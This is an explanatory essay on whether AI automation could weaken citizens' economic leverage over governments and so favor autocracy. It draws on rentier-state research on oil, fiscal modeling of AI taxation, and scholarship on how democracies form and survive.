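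Governments found it easier to raise large armies when they gave political rights to the men who fought, and most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars were also expensive, and people who paid higher taxes demanded a vote. By the late nineteenth century, British and American employers needed educated workers, so public schools appealed even to some of the people who would have to pay for them.

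Fear of revolution also played a part. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who extended the vote in 1832, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But von Knebel doubts that fear of an armed public was the main cause, because countries with many guns are not noticeably more democratic.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to autocracies. South Korea and Taiwan educated their people under authoritarian rule because they needed skilled workers, and both became democracies about two generations later.

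The bargaining account is hard to test because factories, mass armies, schools and voting rights often arrived in the same decades, and only a few countries went through these changes early enough to study over a long period. Bargaining is probably one of several reasons for democracy, in which case removing it would weaken democracy without necessarily ending it.

### How AI could weaken the bargain

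Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies will stop investing in people once AI can do people's jobs. The political version of this argument has four premises:

1. AI does most of the economically valuable work.
2. A few owners receive the income, and the government can easily tax or seize it.
3. The government therefore no longer depends on ordinary citizens for revenue.
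4. Citizens lose leverage, because they can no longer hurt the government much by refusing to work or pay.

AI does not yet do most valuable work. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix 2021) reports that workers' share of American national income fell from about 64 percent in the postwar decades to 58 percent later. Across 59 countries, workers' share fell by 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2013. These declines came before language models, and American workers still received more than half of national income. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay that defends the argument, concedes that today's heavy investment in AI does not show that workers have become irrelevant.

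AI income is also harder to tax than the argument assumes. Most European countries tax labor more heavily than capital, so they lose revenue when income moves from workers to the owners of machines. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union. In its main scenario, automation makes the economy 12 percent larger, but government deficits grow by nearly 1 percent of the economy if public services keep up with demand. If governments hold services at their old level, deficits shrink by 1.5 percent. But if foreigners own the additional machines, deficits grow even with services held at that level, because income paid abroad escapes some taxes.

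Governments could change their tax rules. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a tax on AI income that rises to 40 percent. In the model, companies respond by supplying less AI, which cuts output to about 78 percent of what it would have been without the tax. This response reduces the expected tax revenue by only 5 to 25 percent. Companies can't avoid the tax by moving computers abroad, mostly because the modeled tax applies to the value of AI wherever the computers are.

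Automation would reduce citizens' leverage only after the state had found a reliable way to collect income from AI. Until then, automation could make the state depend more on its remaining taxpayers.

### What a general strike would cost

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a month, 60 of them from taxes on labor. A general strike costs it all 60, plus half of the other 40, because many companies cannot operate without staff. Years later, AI does much of the work. Labor taxes now provide only 20 of the 100 units, and a strike reduces the other revenue by only a tenth. In both periods the government has savings of 120 units. (All the numbers are invented.)

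| | Labor provides 60% of revenue | Labor provides 20% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Labor taxes lost per month | 60 | 20 |
| Other revenue lost per month | 20 | 8 |
| Total lost per month | 80 | 28 |
| How long savings cover the loss | 1.5 months | 4.3 months |

If strikers can live without wages for two months, the government runs out of money before they do in the earlier period, but in the later period it can wait until they run out.

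Workers could lose leverage even if they paid as much tax as before. If total revenue rose from 100 to 300 units a month while labor taxes stayed at 60, labor's share would fall from 60 to 20 percent. A strike would leave the government with 216 units a month, more than twice the original 100.

Strikes also hurt governments politically, because closed hospitals and stopped trains make voters angry, whoever pays the taxes. And a few workers might gain the leverage that the others lost. If all 80 units of non-labor revenue came from AI, and 500 technicians could shut down half of it, their strike would cost the government 40 units a month, more than a strike by everyone else would.

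### What happened in oil states

Some governments already live on income that requires little work from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most examples are oil producers. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who observed that a government with oil money can grow without taxing anyone, and can afford to bribe or coerce its critics. Later scholars described this by reversing an old slogan to "no representation without taxation".

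Researchers disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In 2001 Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing countries with one another cannot show what oil does to any one of them. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on resources was not associated with a loss of democracy.

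In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

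If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect autocrats only when their governments captured the profits. AI profits now go mainly to companies, as oil profits did in the 1950s. An AI boom might therefore not make a government independent of its citizens until that government taxed or took over those companies.

The effect also seems to work in reverse. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in those decades anyway, but after adjusting for the general trend among these producers, democracy scores were still about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale 15 years after the peak. Government revenue fell and protests increased, as the theory predicts.

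Other researchers think the effect is much narrower. Smith and Waldner find it almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and think oil may have helped new democracies elsewhere. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) examined 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found signs of a curse when they did not account for countries' existing democratic institutions. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge oil discovery has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts.

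Researchers agree more widely that oil helps existing autocracies survive than that it turns democracies into autocracies. Ross (2015) calls the evidence that it helps autocracies survive robust. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, call it substantial, although they see no consensus that a political resource curse exists. The comparison with oil therefore gives more support to the claim that AI income would keep autocrats in power than to the claim that it would turn democracies into autocracies.

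Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes may still look after them. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to help citizens, exaggerates in saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Drago and Laine cite a comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-serving autocrats and similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. One explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare. Better surveillance could remove that incentive to help citizens too, as Xu's study of the Golden Shield suggests.

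### How AI differs from oil

AI could make rulers even less dependent on their citizens than oil has. Oil runs out, and an oil state still has to hire people as police, soldiers and officials. AI may eventually do some of those jobs.

In other ways, AI is a less dependable source of income than oil. A government that owns an oil field can hire foreign contractors to pump the oil, which stays in the ground if they leave. AI income would depend on the same engineers and foreign chips that a ruler needs to automate his government, and he could lose either.

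Competition among AI companies also affects how easily a ruler can seize the gains from AI. Oil producers have cooperated through their cartel, OPEC, to keep prices high. If many AI companies compete instead, they have to cut their prices, and most of the benefit goes to their customers. A bakery that gets cheap bookkeeping may sell cheaper bread, and a ruler cannot seize that gain as he could seize an oil field. The profits of a single dominant AI company would be much easier to seize.

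AI wealth may also be easier to move. Boix expects digital know-how to cross borders easily, whereas von Knebel worries that data and computing power will be as fixed in place as oil. Both could be right, since a company can copy a model to another country in hours but can't move a data center. A government would then have more power over companies that need local electricity and buildings than over those that only sell software in the country.

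### New allies for the ruler

Rulers bargain with elites as well as with ordinary citizens. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his research on dictatorships, Kaire (2026) suggests that an AI boom could help a ruler escape the party officials and generals who now limit his power. A boom makes new people rich, and if they owe their success to the ruler, he can rely on them instead.

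Kaire's main example is China. Xi Jinping has put one of his closest allies in charge of a new commission that oversees science and technology. The state has promoted AI companies that share Xi's priorities and disciplined entrepreneurs who are more independent. Kaire says we don't yet know how far this will go.

The effect on repression is uncertain. Kaire's book argues that dictators who open up their economies often repress the opposition to reassure powerful insiders, who fear losing influence to newcomers. A ruler with weak insiders has less need to do so. An AI boom could therefore remove both a motive for repression and people who might have prevented it.

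### Why rich democracies might survive

Boix argues that people accept democracy when losing an election would hurt them less than imposing a dictatorship would. AI could make the rich either more or less willing to accept it. Greater inequality would give them more to fear from voters. But economic growth would make higher taxes easier for them to bear, and governments would find it harder to tax wealth that could be moved abroad.

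Boix thought AI would most likely replace everyone except very skilled workers. If it replaced them too, all income would go to the owners of capital. Language models have since become good at programming and other skilled work, so very skilled workers look less safe from replacement than they did in 2021.

Boix counts 69 democracies that collapsed into dictatorship between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an average income above $10,000. Since then, elected leaders in countries such as Hungary and Poland have weakened courts and the press, though voters eventually removed both governments. But all of these countries relied on human workers, so we can't tell from their record whether wealth alone would protect a democracy that didn't need them.

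Boix also expects elections to correct some of the damage. If automation hurts most voters, politicians who want to win have a reason to retrain workers, tax the winners or slow the technology down. This works only if politicians answer to voters more than to donors. The richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 percent in 2012.

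Poorer democracies have less protection. Many countries became richer by making goods with cheap labor, and companies may move that work back to their own countries once robots can do it more cheaply. The poorer countries would then lose jobs and tax revenue without owning the AI that replaced their workers.

### Votes without economic leverage

People who already have the vote may not need economic leverage to keep it. Most pensioners no longer work, but politicians still court them because they vote in large numbers. Taking the vote away from most of the population would also be much harder than withholding it was in 1800, because people would have to accept losing something they think of as theirs. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) observes that the people with the most political influence often pay less than their fair share of tax, so the link between taxes and representation may already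 be weak.

However, a leader can keep elections and still make them unfair, and voters may then need strikes or protests to defend their rights. Von Knebel cites research showing that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they start to become more autocratic. Economic development makes this decline less likely to begin but does not seem to stop it once it has begun.

Governments could also spread the ownership of AI. Boix discusses giving everyone some capital at birth and letting them spend only what it earns. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes current American proposals, including Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, which technology companies would pay into, and Sam Altman's American Equity Fund, which would distribute gains from owning AI.

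*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that redistribution can make citizens more dependent on the state. A woman who lives on monthly government payments may hesitate to protest if officials can stop the payments. She would be safer owning shares that the government could not take without going to court, but only if the court was independent.

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled resource wealth well. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and it now saves much of the income in a public fund. One reader of the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway differs from countries such as Congo in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. Democracy also survived oil in the United States, but Smith and Waldner describe research that found elections for governor were less competitive in states with more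 oil and coal income. Resource wealth may therefore weaken political competition without ending democracy.

AI could also give citizens back some leverage by making it easier to organize. A small tenants' group could use it to translate leaflets, plan a march or challenge an eviction. In 2021 Boix found little evidence that digital technology had helped opposition movements turn autocracies into democracies. Since then, young protesters in Bangladesh and Nepal have used social media to help bring down governments. But many Chinese chatbots refuse to help people organize, and even a well-organized strike puts little pressure on a government that doesn't need the strikers' work.

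### Which governments this would favor

If AI replaced most workers, citizens would lose leverage under both kinds of government. Autocrats would gain the most security, because their subjects have little leverage besides their economic role and the threat of revolt. Citizens of a strong democracy would still have votes and courts, but less power to defend them if a leader attacked them. Weak democracies would be in the most danger, since their courts already offer little protection.

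Bremmer reaches a similar conclusion from his J-curve, which plots a country's stability against its openness. He defines openness as covering both politics and the free movement of people, goods and information, and stability as the ability of institutions to absorb shocks (*The J curve*, The Philippine Star, 2021). The curve is J-shaped because open countries, at its right-hand end, are more stable than closed ones.

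In his Nepali Times essay, Bremmer expects AI eventually to reverse the curve, leaving closed countries the most stable. He attributes this to concentrated control of the best data and models, not to states no longer needing taxpayers. He also expects the United States to become more centralized, with a small group of technology owners gaining influence over public life. If he is right, AI would favor autocracy partly by making democracies more like autocracies.

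The J-curve illustrates this argument but is not separate evidence for it, because Bremmer does not measure how AI has changed any country's position. IMD's *From the J Curve to the L Curve* argues that stability now depends less on openness than on the ability to develop and govern advanced technology. By that standard, a democracy with its own AI industry could be more stable than an autocracy that had to import its AI.

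Bremmer thinks open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, could prevent the reversal. Engineers and activists in Taiwan are building one on top of China's DeepSeek. Widely available models would also make it harder for one company or government to collect most of the income from AI, although the owners of chips and power stations could still charge people to run the models.
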